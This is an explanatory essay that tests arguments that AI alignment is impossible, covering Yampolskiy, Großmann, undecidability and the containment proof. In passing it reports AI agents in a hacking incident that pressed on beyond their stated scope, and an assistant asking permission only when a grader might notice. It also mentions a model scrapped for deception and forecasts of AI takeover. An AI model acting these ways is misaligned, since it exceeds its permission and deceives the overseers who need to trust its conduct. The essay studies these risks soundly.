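# Arguments that aligning AI is impossible or bound to fail, and how to evaluate them

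## What it means to say that alignment is impossible or that failure is inevitable

An AI system is aligned if it acts on the aims, or within the limits, that people intend for it. Alignment is also the name of the research field that tries to bring this about. The concern is older than the field. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a machine a purpose had better be sure it is the one they really want. Much of the field treats alignment as a difficult engineering problem, but some researchers argue that it is impossible, or that any success must eventually break down. Their arguments mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work that people can do, and superintelligence, which would far exceed people at that work.

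Aligning an AI can involve four tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Suppose an assistant program tidies a person's computer and must never delete a file without permission. Somebody has to choose the alignment target, which is what the system should conform to. Here it is a rule about files, but it could be an instruction, a person's preferences or a whole set of values. Somebody then has to build an assistant that keeps the rule. Somebody may also want to verify that this particular assistant keeps it, which is different work from building it. And somebody has to stay in control afterwards, able to notice misbehavior, stop the program and correct it. An assistant may keep the rule even though nobody can prove that it does. It may also be proven to keep a rule that its owner turns out not to want.

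Present AI differs most from ordinary software in how it is built. Engineers train a language model rather than writing its behavior line by line. They take a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and adjust the numbers until the network predicts text well across an enormous body of writing. Then they train it further on examples of good conduct and on reward, a score for each output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training pushes the first network toward answers that the second scores highly. Other methods learn directly from the comparisons or generate the feedback from written principles. As Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, the model must in every case generalize from a finite set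 of preferences, examples or principles to situations outside its training.

The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. An assistant that always asks before deleting something can earn the same score as one that asks only when a grader might notice. A system can also recognize what people intended and still act against it. Großmann recounts a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote that the exploit was outside the "intended scope" but that the agents should continue anyway, because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

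### A ladder of claims

"Alignment is impossible" can mean several things. From weak to strong:

1. Alignment is hard, and nobody yet knows how to do it reliably.
2. Nobody can guarantee it. No method gives certainty that a powerful system will meet its target in every situation.
3. Nobody can verify it in general. No single procedure takes any AI system whatever and correctly reports whether it is aligned.
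4. No aligned system can exist. Every possible system violates the target somewhere.
5. Failure will happen whatever anyone does.

No program can correctly determine from code, for every possible assistant, whether the assistant will ever delete a file without permission. This follows from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) cites a similar result from research on operating systems, that under surprisingly weak assumptions it is undecidable whether access rights to a given object are safe. Undecidable means that no single program answers the question correctly for every input.

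An assistant that is safe, in the sense that it never deletes a file without the user's approval, is easy to build. It can run under an account that has no right to delete or overwrite files, and send each deletion request to a short separate program that shows the user the file's name and waits for a click. An engineer can check that program in an afternoon. The language model doesn't need checking, because the operating system blocks any attempt it makes to delete or overwrite files directly. Safe assistants can therefore exist even though no general method can determine whether any given assistant is safe. In fact, the undecidability of safety implies that some assistants are safe, because if all of them were unsafe, a checker could answer "unsafe" every time and always be right.

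The example is an easy case because a single command separates what the assistant may do from what it may not, whereas no single command can be blocked to enforce "never harm anyone". Even in this easy case a guarantee is impossible, since the operating system may have a bug or the memory chip a fault. But an assistant without a guarantee may still run for ten years without losing anything.

Failure isn't inevitable just because no perfect system exists. Suppose every useful assistant has some rare input on which it deletes a file unasked. That input may never come up, and if it does, a backup restores the file. An argument that failure is inevitable needs further premises about how often the input arises, how long the system runs, and whether anyone can repair the damage. Failure could also be inevitable even though aligned systems exist, if later updates always make them misaligned. The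 ladder therefore orders the claims roughly by strength, but a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. The strongest claim also tends to depend on an unstated condition, that somebody builds the system.

### Who argues for impossibility, and from what

The premises fall into four families. Computability arguments start from proofs that no program can answer every question about what other programs will do. Their proponents infer that nobody can check or contain a sufficiently powerful AI system.

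Arguments from optimization pressure concern how strongly a process selects for high values of its objective. When the objective is a proxy for what people want, strong selection can produce reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the proxy but does worse at what people wanted.

Evolutionary arguments start from the observation that things that persist and copy themselves become more common, whatever their designers intended. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who has written up much of Landry's reasoning, apply this idea to the physical needs of machines under the name "substrate-needs convergence".

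Thermodynamic arguments start from the premise that few possible arrangements of a system are orderly, so order decays unless something keeps working to maintain it. Their proponents treat alignment as one of these orderly arrangements and expect small errors to accumulate until it is lost.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made perhaps the most sweeping case, drawing on impossibility results from many fields. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He illustrates four types of control with a self-driving car. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately when a passenger tells it to, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it responds to the same order by pulling over at the first safe place. Under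 aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good. He argues that none of the four provides both safety and control with 100% certainty.

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox. A system given the order "Disobey!" cannot follow it, because obeying would mean disobeying. The logic is sound, but it rules out only obedience to every order, including self-contradictory ones, which nobody needs. A system that carries out every order it can and reports the rest avoids the paradox. Yampolskiy objects to delegated control on the grounds that a machine acting on the wishes of some wiser, extrapolated humanity would be serving people other than those now alive. He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises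 that trade safety against control and guarantee neither.

This is a claim about guarantees. Yampolskiy concludes that the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI", never AI that is 100% safe. He deliberately considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps redesigning itself, and grants that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully verifiable and controllable. To argue that anything less than 100% is not safe enough, he adds that for existential threats "there is no such thing as partial safety". That is a judgment about acceptable risk that no theorem establishes. It is also hard to reconcile with another passage in the paper, where he says people might give up some capability for some control and get a very beneficial system that poses "only a limited degree of risk".

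The same conflation of claims appears in a podcast interview with Yampolskiy, which *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down into numbered premises. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have zero bugs and stay that way for a hundred years or more, with no second chance after an existential failure. In the reconstruction, the conclusion is both that the problem is "effectively unsolvable in the long run" and that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, as if these were one claim. The zero-bugs premise is also too strong, because some bugs, such as a misspelled menu, are harmless.

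Yampolskiy rightly points out that nobody has proved the control problem solvable either. But he also quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, who argues that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design of mind, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky also notes that "impossible" can mean either that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms or only that "I can't see any way to do that."

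### Großmann's three claims

Gerrit Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, published the most recent broad statement of the case in November 2026. Großmann argues that alignment is not well defined, that it is not solvable even when it is defined, and that solving it would not be sufficient.

The target of alignment is hard to define partly because people disagree about what they want, partly because their behavior is poor evidence of it, and partly because what they want changes, sometimes under the influence of AI systems themselves. Großmann also warns against judging alignment in hindsight, a concern that applies to every argument that failure is inevitable. Suppose an AI system in the year 2000 had invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and its makers had been delighted. If Transformers later did great harm, a critic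 who judges only by consequences could call the original system misaligned. By that standard, almost any disaster counts as an alignment failure and the claim that alignment will fail becomes nearly unfalsifiable, so the target has to be fixed beforehand.

Großmann uses "not solvable" more narrowly than the title suggests, to mean that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended deployment. He writes that "narrow, well-specified objectives can be achieved under restricted conditions", and that the hardness proofs are worst-case results, which concern the hardest members of a class and do not settle the question for restricted systems or properties. The paper therefore belongs with the claims about guarantees and general verification, and does not claim that no aligned system can exist.

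Großmann argues that even near-perfect alignment would not be enough, because rare failures add up. At one failure per million uses, a system that people use ten million times a day fails about ten times a day. The arithmetic is right, but how much it matters depends on the kind of failure. Backups can restore ten deleted files a day, but even one irreversible catastrophe would be unacceptable.

To support the claim of insufficiency, Großmann cites experiments in which groups of AI agents behave worse than agents working alone. In one, organizations of agents built from models trained on the same ethical principles met business goals better than single agents did, but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that none of these experiments establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The experiments are good evidence that safety training does not carry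 over reliably from one agent to a group, but weaker evidence about agents that are aligned.

Other impossibility theorems concern how to choose a goal when people want different things. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for turning every possible set of individual rankings into one collective ranking can satisfy three mild-looking conditions together: that the group prefers x to y whenever everyone does, that its ordering of x and y depends only on how individuals order x and y, and that no one person dictates the result. Peter Eckersley brought results of this sort to AI in 2018, and as Großmann summarizes them, no single objective can satisfy every reasonable demand. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, finds the plurality of human values "far from impossible to handle", according to Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, and gives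 the example of a machine that maximizes the sum of everyone's utilities. Such a sum avoids Arrow's result because it uses how strongly people want things as well as how they rank them, though it needs some way to compare one person's wants with another's. Once people have settled on a goal, by vote or by decree, whether a system can meet it is still an open question, and these theorems don't rule out, for example, an assistant perfectly aligned with a dictator.

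### Russell's "impossible" and Christiano's "high risk"

In October 2026, The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* carried Russell's reaction to OpenAI's decision to scrap a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed the model to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reports that he called it unattainable to build a machine perfectly aligned with people, one that knows exactly what they want. He said he regretted having introduced the term in 2014. He objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a person states an objective and the machine pursues it. The person can then get exactly what they asked for and still be harmed, as King Midas was when his food turned to gold.

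Russell already held this position in 2020, when Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* reported his view that a fixed reward function will inevitably produce misaligned AI, because nobody can list and weigh every goal and exception. The article also described an alternative, machines that stay uncertain about human preferences and keep learning them. Russell's "inevitably" therefore applies only to AI built with a fixed reward function. In the October interview he also called for mandatory state certification of models before release, as with passenger aircraft, which suggests he thinks some models could qualify. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher far less worried than Russell, also grants that perfect control is impossible. In ZN.ua's *Чи вийде ШІ з-під людського контролю* he compares AI to aviation too, and concludes that gradual improvement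 will let people keep control.

Forecasts of disaster are a different kind of claim. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", by which Christiano meant AI systems that pursue their own goals and that nobody can stop. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow development and so lower the risk, but he thought it would be exceptionally high even then. In an interview days later, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers continue without precautions that would slow them down.

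These numbers are alarming, and they depend on what people do. An inevitability argument yields a number that stays the same whatever people do, unless nobody builds the system. Even a forecast that is close to certain differs from a claim of inevitability. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade (*The Problem*, 2024). But the institute also demands that development stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. Großmann quotes this demand in order to criticize it, but it makes sense only if someone might solve the problem.

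In remarks that Yampolskiy quotes, Christiano reasoned that researchers usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible, so early failures are weak evidence of how hard it is. He added that a proof of impossibility would be useful because it would help everyone agree not to build dangerous systems.

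## How to test an argument from impossibility or inevitability

An impossibility theorem is a proof that nothing of a defined kind can meet a defined requirement. An argument that applies such a theorem to real AI systems has four parts. Definitions state what counts as an AI system and what it has to do. Idealizations, such as a computer with unlimited memory, simplify the world enough for mathematics to apply. The theorem follows logically from the definitions and idealizations. The bridging premise is the assumption that the systems and requirements in the theorem match real AI systems and what people need from them.

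In Yampolskiy's "Disobey!" paradox, the definition is that a controlled system carries out orders literally. The idealization is that any sentence can be an order, including a sentence about obedience. The theorem is that no system carries out every order. The weak part is the bridging premise that people are safe only with a system that carries out every order, because nobody needs a system to obey contradictory orders.

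Disputes usually concern the bridging premise, because a competent reader can check a proof line by line but has no such procedure for checking that a definition matches the world. Even writing the definitions can take years. Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, describes early work on mutual exclusion, the problem of keeping two programs from using the same resource at once. Researchers published one algorithm after another without a formal model, and each paper seemed to solve a slightly different problem. Then Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard set out to prove a very simple impossibility result, which required them to define exactly which behavior counted as correct and which programs counted as candidates. Researchers have no such agreed definitions for "aligned" or "AGI".

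### "No checker works for every program"

Many arguments go wrong over the order of "every" and "some". Compare two claims about programs that check other programs:

- For every checker, there is some program that it fails on.
- There is some program that every checker fails on.

Undecidability theorems establish that every checker for certain properties fails on at least one program. It doesn't follow that there is one program every checker fails on, just as "everybody has a mother" doesn't imply that one woman is everybody's mother. In fact, no such program exists. The right answer for any single program is either yes or no, so either a checker that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" is right about it.

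That trick is useless in practice, since nobody knows which of the two checkers to trust. An engineer wants a proof that a particular program has a particular property. Such proofs often exist, but not always. For any fixed, consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, some programs run forever although nobody can prove it from those axioms. So an argument that nobody could ever certify an aligned AGI needs the further premise that no aligned AGI can be proved aligned, which Rice's theorem doesn't establish.

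### Three ways around a theorem

Computer scientists work around the halting problem by restricting the class of programs. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But as the blog post *are impossibility proofs possible* (2009) points out, it is often easy to see that a real program stops, for example because all its loops run a fixed number of times. Byron Cook of Microsoft worked on a tool called TERMINATOR that had good success in discovering whether programs could hang. Tools of this kind typically look for a quantity that shrinks on every pass through a loop and can't shrink forever, such as the number of files left to process. Turing's theorem doesn't rule out such tools, because they can answer "don't know" when they find no such quantity.

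A proof that a problem is impossible or very hard in general may not apply to the narrower class of cases that arise in practice. Predicting how an arbitrary protein will fold is a very hard computational problem, but Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* points out that biology gets by with proteins that fold reliably. The article adds that some theorems of this sort do matter in practice. Whether a theorem matters depends on whether the narrower class still contains what people need. Programmers mean their loops to end, so a tool can often prove that a loop ends by finding a quantity that shrinks with each pass. Nobody has found a comparably simple sign of alignment in a trained neural network.

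A second way is to relax the requirement. Suppose several computers must agree on whether to record or discard a bank transfer, and one of them may crash. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) assumes that messages always arrive but may take any length of time, and that the computers have no synchronized clocks. A computer therefore can't tell whether another has crashed or is just slow. The paper proves that if a protocol can reach either decision and never lets two computers decide differently, it has a possible run in which no computer ever decides.

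The proof has two steps. A state is open if both decisions are still possible. The first step shows that some starting state is open. If none were, changing the computers' inputs one at a time would turn a starting state that leads to "discard" into one that leads to "record", so two starting states that differ in only one computer's input would lead to opposite decisions. But if that computer crashes immediately, the others can run identically from both states and must reach the same decision, which is a contradiction. The second step shows that, from any open state, some order of events delivers the next message due and leaves the state open. Repeating this forever gives a run in which every message arrives and no computer decides.

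Such a run requires message delays to keep falling in exactly the wrong places forever. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their results "do not show that such problems cannot be 'solved' in practice". They suggested either more realistic assumptions about timing, which would let a computer treat a long silence as a crash, or a weaker requirement, such as reaching a decision with probability 1. They also gave a protocol that always works if a majority of the computers are running at the start and none crashes later.

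The theorem covers only deterministic programs. Michael Ben-Or had already published a randomized protocol in 1983, in which undecided computers toss coins. Brooker (2014), in *Distributed Consensus*, describes this approach as beating impossibility "with probability one". In a simplified version with five computers, all five coins match in one round out of 16 on average. The chance that they never match in 200 rounds is about 1 in 400,000. An endless run is still possible, but its probability is zero.

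The theorem was still useful to engineers. It implies that every asynchronous protocol for committing transactions has a "window of vulnerability", during which one slow computer can hold up all the others. But engineers could keep building such systems. In a passage quoted in the blog post *impossibility proofs*, Lynch remarks that developers who keep trying after an impossibility proof aren't necessarily obstinate, because their goals may be flexible. The goals for a database usually are flexible, since a stalled transaction causes a delay and can be retried. But if an AI failure can't be undone, even a small probability of it may be too high.

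The third way is to find a faulty premise. Quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and smaller things, generally gives only the probabilities of a measurement's possible results. Some physicists suspected that particles have further properties, called hidden variables, that settle each result in advance. In 1932 John von Neumann published what looked like a proof that hidden variables can't exist. According to *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* (Mermin, 1993), it discouraged generations of graduate students from looking for them.

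Von Neumann assumed, in effect, that if one quantity is the sum of two others, its hidden value must be the sum of theirs. Mermin tests this on a particle's spin, which always comes out as +1 or −1 when measured along any direction. Let A be the spin along one axis and B the spin along another at right angles to it. Their hidden values can only add up to −2, 0 or 2. But A + B equals √2 times the spin along the diagonal, so measuring it gives √2 or −√2, and no hidden values can satisfy the assumption. Quantum mechanics requires the averages over many particles to add up, but it gives no reason why the values should add up in each particle, since nobody can measure A and B together.

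The philosopher Grete Hermann pointed out the gap in 1935, but physicists seem to have ignored her. In 1952 David Bohm published a hidden-variables theory that agrees with the predictions of quantum mechanics, and in 1966 John Bell rediscovered Hermann's objection. *Hidden Variables and Nonlocality in Quantum Mechanics* finds that von Neumann's theorem is valid but that his analysis of what it implies for hidden variables is flawed, which means the bridging premise was false.

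People still argue about this. *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018) defends von Neumann by arguing that additivity is part of what he meant by A + B, so it needs no justification. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, reply that another of his assumptions already defines the sum, so additivity is a substantive claim that can be false. Bohm's theory survives on either reading. But Bell, who had objected to von Neumann's proof, went on to prove theorems from weaker assumptions that rule out large classes of hidden-variables theories, which shows that a flawed impossibility proof can be followed by a sound one.

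Physicists call such results no-go theorems. *No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti, 2021) analyzes them as contradictions between a goal and the rest of the derivation, which includes the physical assumptions, the mathematics that represents them and the theoretical framework. Sometimes the contradiction is with accepted background knowledge instead of the goal. Logic alone doesn't determine which of these to give up. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved, under five stated conditions, that the symmetries of space and time can't combine with symmetries among kinds of particle except in a trivial way. Work on combining them largely stopped. Within a few years, three groups with other aims found a nontrivial combination, which physicists now call supersymmetry. The theorem had an unstated assumption about which kind of algebra represents symmetries, and the three groups had unknowingly used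 a more general kind.

Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are best understood at first as "go theorems", because they show researchers which assumptions to consider dropping. That is good advice, but his main examples are theorems that physicists got around, so they don't show how often this happens.

### A barrier that held

Inventors of perpetual-motion machines failed because what they wanted contradicts the first law of thermodynamics. They wanted a machine that does useful work in each cycle and returns to its starting state, with no energy coming in. By the first law, the change in a machine's internal energy is the heat it takes in minus the work it does, or ΔU = Q − W. Over a full cycle ΔU is zero, and with no heat coming in Q is also zero, so W is zero and the machine does no net work.

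Restricting the class of machines doesn't help, because the derivation doesn't depend on whether a perpetual motion machine uses wheels, magnets or weights. Relaxing the requirement doesn't help either, because conservation of energy rules out any surplus of work, however small. The premise is about as secure as any in science, because physicists and chemists have tested it in many experiments unrelated to perpetual motion. The blog post *no go theorems* (2013) says that thermodynamics rules out these machines "as historically understood". A self-winding watch is possible, but it takes its energy from the movements of the wearer's wrist.

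Yampolskiy compares controlling AI to building a perpetual motion machine, which conservation of energy rules out. For the comparison to hold, he would need a similar constraint on every possible AI design, supported by strong evidence from outside the argument. His premise about bugs isn't such a constraint, because the number of harmful bugs varies from program to program and programmers can reduce it.

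### Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than forty results that bear on AI and sorts them by mechanism into five groups. It traces most of the results to a mismatch of size, as when a finite set of examples must single out one rule among infinitely many.

| Mechanism | Source of the obstacle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A formal system or program can't settle every question about programs or numbers | Rice's theorem |
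| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same evidence | Behavior alone doesn't reveal preferences: a chess player who loses may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well |
| Induction | Limited experience fits many rules that disagree about new cases | "No free lunch" theorems: with all possible problems weighted equally, every learning method does equally well on average |
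| Tradeoffs | Desirable properties conflict | Arrow's theorem on collective rankings |
| Intractability | A solution exists but costs too much time or memory | Shallow neural networks lose efficiency when they imitate deep ones |

They also separate results about formal models from results about systems that learn from data.

The classification is useful because each mechanism calls for a different remedy. If an argument rests on indistinguishability, more data of the same kind won't help, but an extra assumption might. If it rests on induction, its weak point is often that it weights all possible problems equally, when the real world has regularities that a learner can exploit. If it rests on a tradeoff, there is no technical fix, and somebody has to choose what to give up.

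Brcic and Yampolskiy also record which claims have been proved. They mark Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it, as unproven. They note that the claim that nobody can fully explain an AI's decisions relies on treating an explanation as a mathematical proof. They list Yampolskiy's own uncontrollability result as proved "under degenerate conditions", meaning self-contradictory orders, and add that the same proof would apply to control over other people and even over oneself. People work safely with colleagues they can't control in this sense, so safety must require less than this kind of control.

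The survey concludes that proofs of 100% safety are unobtainable, partly because deduction has limits and partly because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. It also says that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable", but it doesn't demonstrate this for advanced AI or specify how high a probability would be enough.

### Tendencies and outcomes

Inevitability arguments need a different test, because they usually start from a tendency. Steel rusts, for example, but trains still cross the Forth Bridge in Scotland, which opened in 1890, because crews keep painting it. Someone who claims that a tendency makes failure inevitable has to identify a pressure toward failure, show that it never falls below some minimum strength, and explain why no counter-pressure can match it.

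A system's hazard rate is the probability that it fails in a given year if it hasn't failed before. Whether this rate has a minimum above zero matters more than it may seem to. If the rate never drops below 1%, the system's chance of lasting a century is at most 37%, and its chance of lasting a thousand years is at most about 1 in 23,000. If the rate instead starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance that the system ever fails is below 2%. Both systems could fail in any year, so the fact that a system could always go wrong doesn't show that it will. The size of the minimum also matters. If the rate stays at one in a million per year, failure is certain eventually, but the chance of it within a century is only about 0.01%.

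Proponents often say least about the counter-pressure from repairs and inspections. Showing that today's repairs fall short isn't enough, because people may improve them. Proponents make a better argument when they link the pressure toward failure to the counter-pressure. If competition rewards companies for deploying unsafe systems and also for cutting their inspection budgets, the counter-pressure weakens as the pressure grows. Opponents must also explain why companies would keep paying for inspections.

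### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy thinks the burden of proof lies on those who believe that AI can be controlled. He says it is standard practice in computer science to show that a problem is solvable before investing in it. Ellen compares alignment researchers to people who kept testing new perpetual-motion machines, and wants funders to spend some of their money looking for a proof of impossibility.

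Distributed computing didn't follow the practice Yampolskiy describes, since in Lynch's account the algorithms for mutual exclusion came before the impossibility proofs. Her own work better supports Ellen's proposal. She and her colleagues tried to prove that *n* programs can't take turns fairly unless the memory variable they share has at least about *n* possible values. When they studied why their attempts kept failing, they found an algorithm that needs only about *n*/2 values.

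Some defenders of alignment argue that because some people are trustworthy, a faithful computer simulation of such a person, running thousands of times faster, would be an aligned superintelligence. Skeptics answer that a decent person might not stay decent with so much power, and that artificial hardware has different physical needs from a brain. Even if the argument shows that an aligned superintelligence is possible, it doesn't provide a practical way to build one.

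Who bears the burden of proof depends on what the claim is used for. Someone who asserts that alignment is impossible needs a proof, and someone who asserts that it is possible needs a method or an example. If neither has one, the question remains open. But a company that wants to release a system capable of killing people needs evidence that this particular system is safe, and the lack of an impossibility proof is not such evidence. Similarly, regulators don't approve a drug merely because nobody has proved it harmful. Yampolskiy and Ellen are therefore right about the burden of proof for deployment, even if alignment turns out to be possible.

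A proof that certainty is unattainable might not change much, because a developer who is content with 99.9% confidence can accept the proof and launch anyway. Ellen aims to show that no method could establish even an acceptably low upper limit on the long-run chance of human extinction, a stronger result that the same developer couldn't dismiss.

### Questions to put to any such argument

1. Does the requirement in the argument match what people need, or is it something stricter, such as obedience to every order or 100% certainty?
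2. Is the conclusion that no aligned system exists, that nobody can certify one, or only that no single method works for all systems?
3. Which idealizations does the proof depend on, and does the conclusion survive without them?
4. Would the same reasoning rule out something that already exists, such as a trustworthy colleague?
5. Could builders avoid the obstacle with a narrower class of systems or a weaker requirement, and would the result still be useful and safe enough?
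6. If failure is supposed to be inevitable, how weak can the pressure get, how soon would it cause failure, and why couldn't people counter it?
7. What observation would count against the bridging premise?

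## Undecidability: why no program can check every AI system

Arguments from computability rest on undisputed theorems, so their weak points are almost always in the premises that connect those theorems to AI. Most of these arguments build on the theorem that no program can solve the halting problem. To solve it, a program would have to take the text of any program P and any input x, and always finish with a correct answer about whether P would eventually stop when run on x. A program here is anything that a Turing machine can run. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and as far as anyone knows, it can carry out every step-by-step calculation that any other computer can.

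To prove the theorem, suppose such a program existed, named `halts`. It could then be used to write a second program, `contrary`, which takes a program's text, uses `halts` to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text as input, and does the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if the prediction is "loops". When `contrary` is given its own text, whatever `halts` predicts about that run is wrong, so `halts` can't exist.

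A more intelligent checker wouldn't help. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that the limit very probably applies to every physical device. Quantum computers can simulate any quantum system, and ordinary computers can simulate quantum computers, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. If that is right, even a superintelligent checker can't solve the halting problem.

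### From a forbidden sentence to the halting problem

Checking for a single forbidden output is at least as hard as the halting problem. The blog post *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023) demonstrates this for a language model that must never advocate violence. Suppose a checker could read any text-producing program and correctly report whether it will ever emit a forbidden sentence. Take any Turing machine T and any input x, and write this program:

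```
repeat:
    run T on x for one more step
    if T has stopped, print the forbidden sentence and stop
    otherwise, print "T is still running"
```

The program emits the forbidden sentence if and only if T stops on x, so we can tell from the checker's verdict whether T stops. Since this works for every T and x, the checker would solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

If a program emits the forbidden sentence, anyone who runs it for long enough will see it. But no program can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones.

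In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. Each program computes a function from inputs to outputs, which is undefined for any input on which the program never stops. His result, now called Rice's theorem, is that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its function has a given property, unless all such functions have it or none do.

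The proof works the same way. We can assume that a program that never stops lacks the property (if it has the property, we use the opposite property instead). We pick some program G that has the property. Given T and x, we write a new program that first runs T on x, ignores the result, and then does whatever G does with its own input. If T stops on x, the new program behaves like G and has the property. If T runs forever, the new program also runs forever without producing any output, so it lacks the property. Anyone who could decide whether a program has the property could decide whether T stops on x.

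Rice's theorem covers what a program does, not how its text looks. A program can easily check whether another program is shorter than a thousand lines. The theorem also covers ordinary properties, such as whether a program adds correctly. The forum discussion *Design, Implement and Verify* gives the example of a program that takes two numbers, a and b, and runs a Turing machine T for a steps. It returns a + b if T is still running and a + b − 1 if T has stopped. The program always adds correctly only if T runs forever, so no checker can tell, for every program, whether it adds correctly, but people can still build pocket calculators that work.

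Rice's theorem would hold even if every AI system ever built were perfectly safe, so it can't be evidence that any particular system is dangerous. Anyone arguing from undecidability to danger needs a further premise about the systems people build.

### Containing a superintelligence

The best-known attempt to supply such a premise is by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Their argument runs as follows:

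1. A superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the output.
2. To contain the machine, a control program must block R whenever running it on D would harm people, and allow it otherwise.
3. The control program must therefore decide in advance whether R will do harm.
4. No program can decide this for every R and D.
5. A superintelligence can simulate any Turing machine on any input, and its programming language contains at least one operation that harms people.
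6. So no program can solve the containment problem.

Premise 4 is the theorem. Its proof uses a program that runs T on an input in isolation and then carries out an operation called HarmHumans, so the program does harm exactly when T stops.

Premise 5 is the bridging premise, because it is supposed to apply a result about all programs to one machine. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects that engineers care about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

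That objection is right about most software, but it doesn't fully refute premise 5, because a single fixed program can have undecidable behavior across its inputs. Suppose R runs whatever program D contains and does harm when that program stops. Then no checker is right about R for every D, even though R never changes.

A better objection is that even if a machine can simulate any program, whether it does harm need not depend on the result. Nobody can predict in general whether programs on a laptop with unlimited memory and no network connection will stop, but anyone can predict that none of them will send an email. People can also carry out any program with pencil and paper, but nobody concludes from this that human behavior is unpredictable in principle. CSER makes the related point that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines.

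Premise 3 is also doubtful, because restraining a program doesn't always require predicting it. A guard that inspects each operation just before it takes effect can block HarmHumans every time without determining whether T will stop. Similarly, a filter on the text-producing program above can withhold the forbidden sentence, which makes the filtered program provably safe even if nobody ever learns whether T stops.

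The guard does need to recognize harmful operations. It can do this for file deletions, but not reliably for an email that persuades somebody to do something harmful three weeks later, because it would have to predict how people will react. This is a serious problem, but it comes from the difficulty of predicting people and defining harm, and has little to do with the halting problem.

Fox also disputes the paper's use of Rice's theorem, and finds that the theorem can't in general settle whether a trait such as "contained" or "moral" is undecidable. This doesn't affect premise 4, which has its own direct proof.

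Alfonseca and colleagues reject the usual way around undecidability, which is to restrict the class of programs. They reason that a superintelligence would run code in a general-purpose language, have powerful sensors and take the whole state of the world as its input, and that people will want such machines for problems like epidemics and climate change. But a program written in a general-purpose language can still be checkable. Engineers have verified an operating system, which also has to handle whatever input arrives. The argument from open-ended input is stronger, because nobody knows how to formally define "harmless" for every state of the world.

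Their conclusion is also milder than their title. They write that people will, in the best case, have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when judging whether a machine is harmful. This passage is missing from the first version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). They point out that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't start a nuclear war, yet people use phones every day. They doubt that this practical confidence extends to superintelligence, but they grant that computability theory can't answer the question. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, cites their proof to call containment "fundamentally unsolvable", then recommends monitoring and human oversight that would keep the error rate low. Haider uses "containment" to mean complete control in every possible scenario, so the two positions are compatible.

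Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard containment would be by comparing it to the "busy beaver" problem of finding which Turing machine with n internal states does the most before it stops. No single program solves this for every n. When they wrote, about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (bbchallenge Collaboration, 2025) has since settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof and confirmed that the 1989 record holder stops after 47,176,870 steps. General methods handled most of the machines, but some needed individual proofs.

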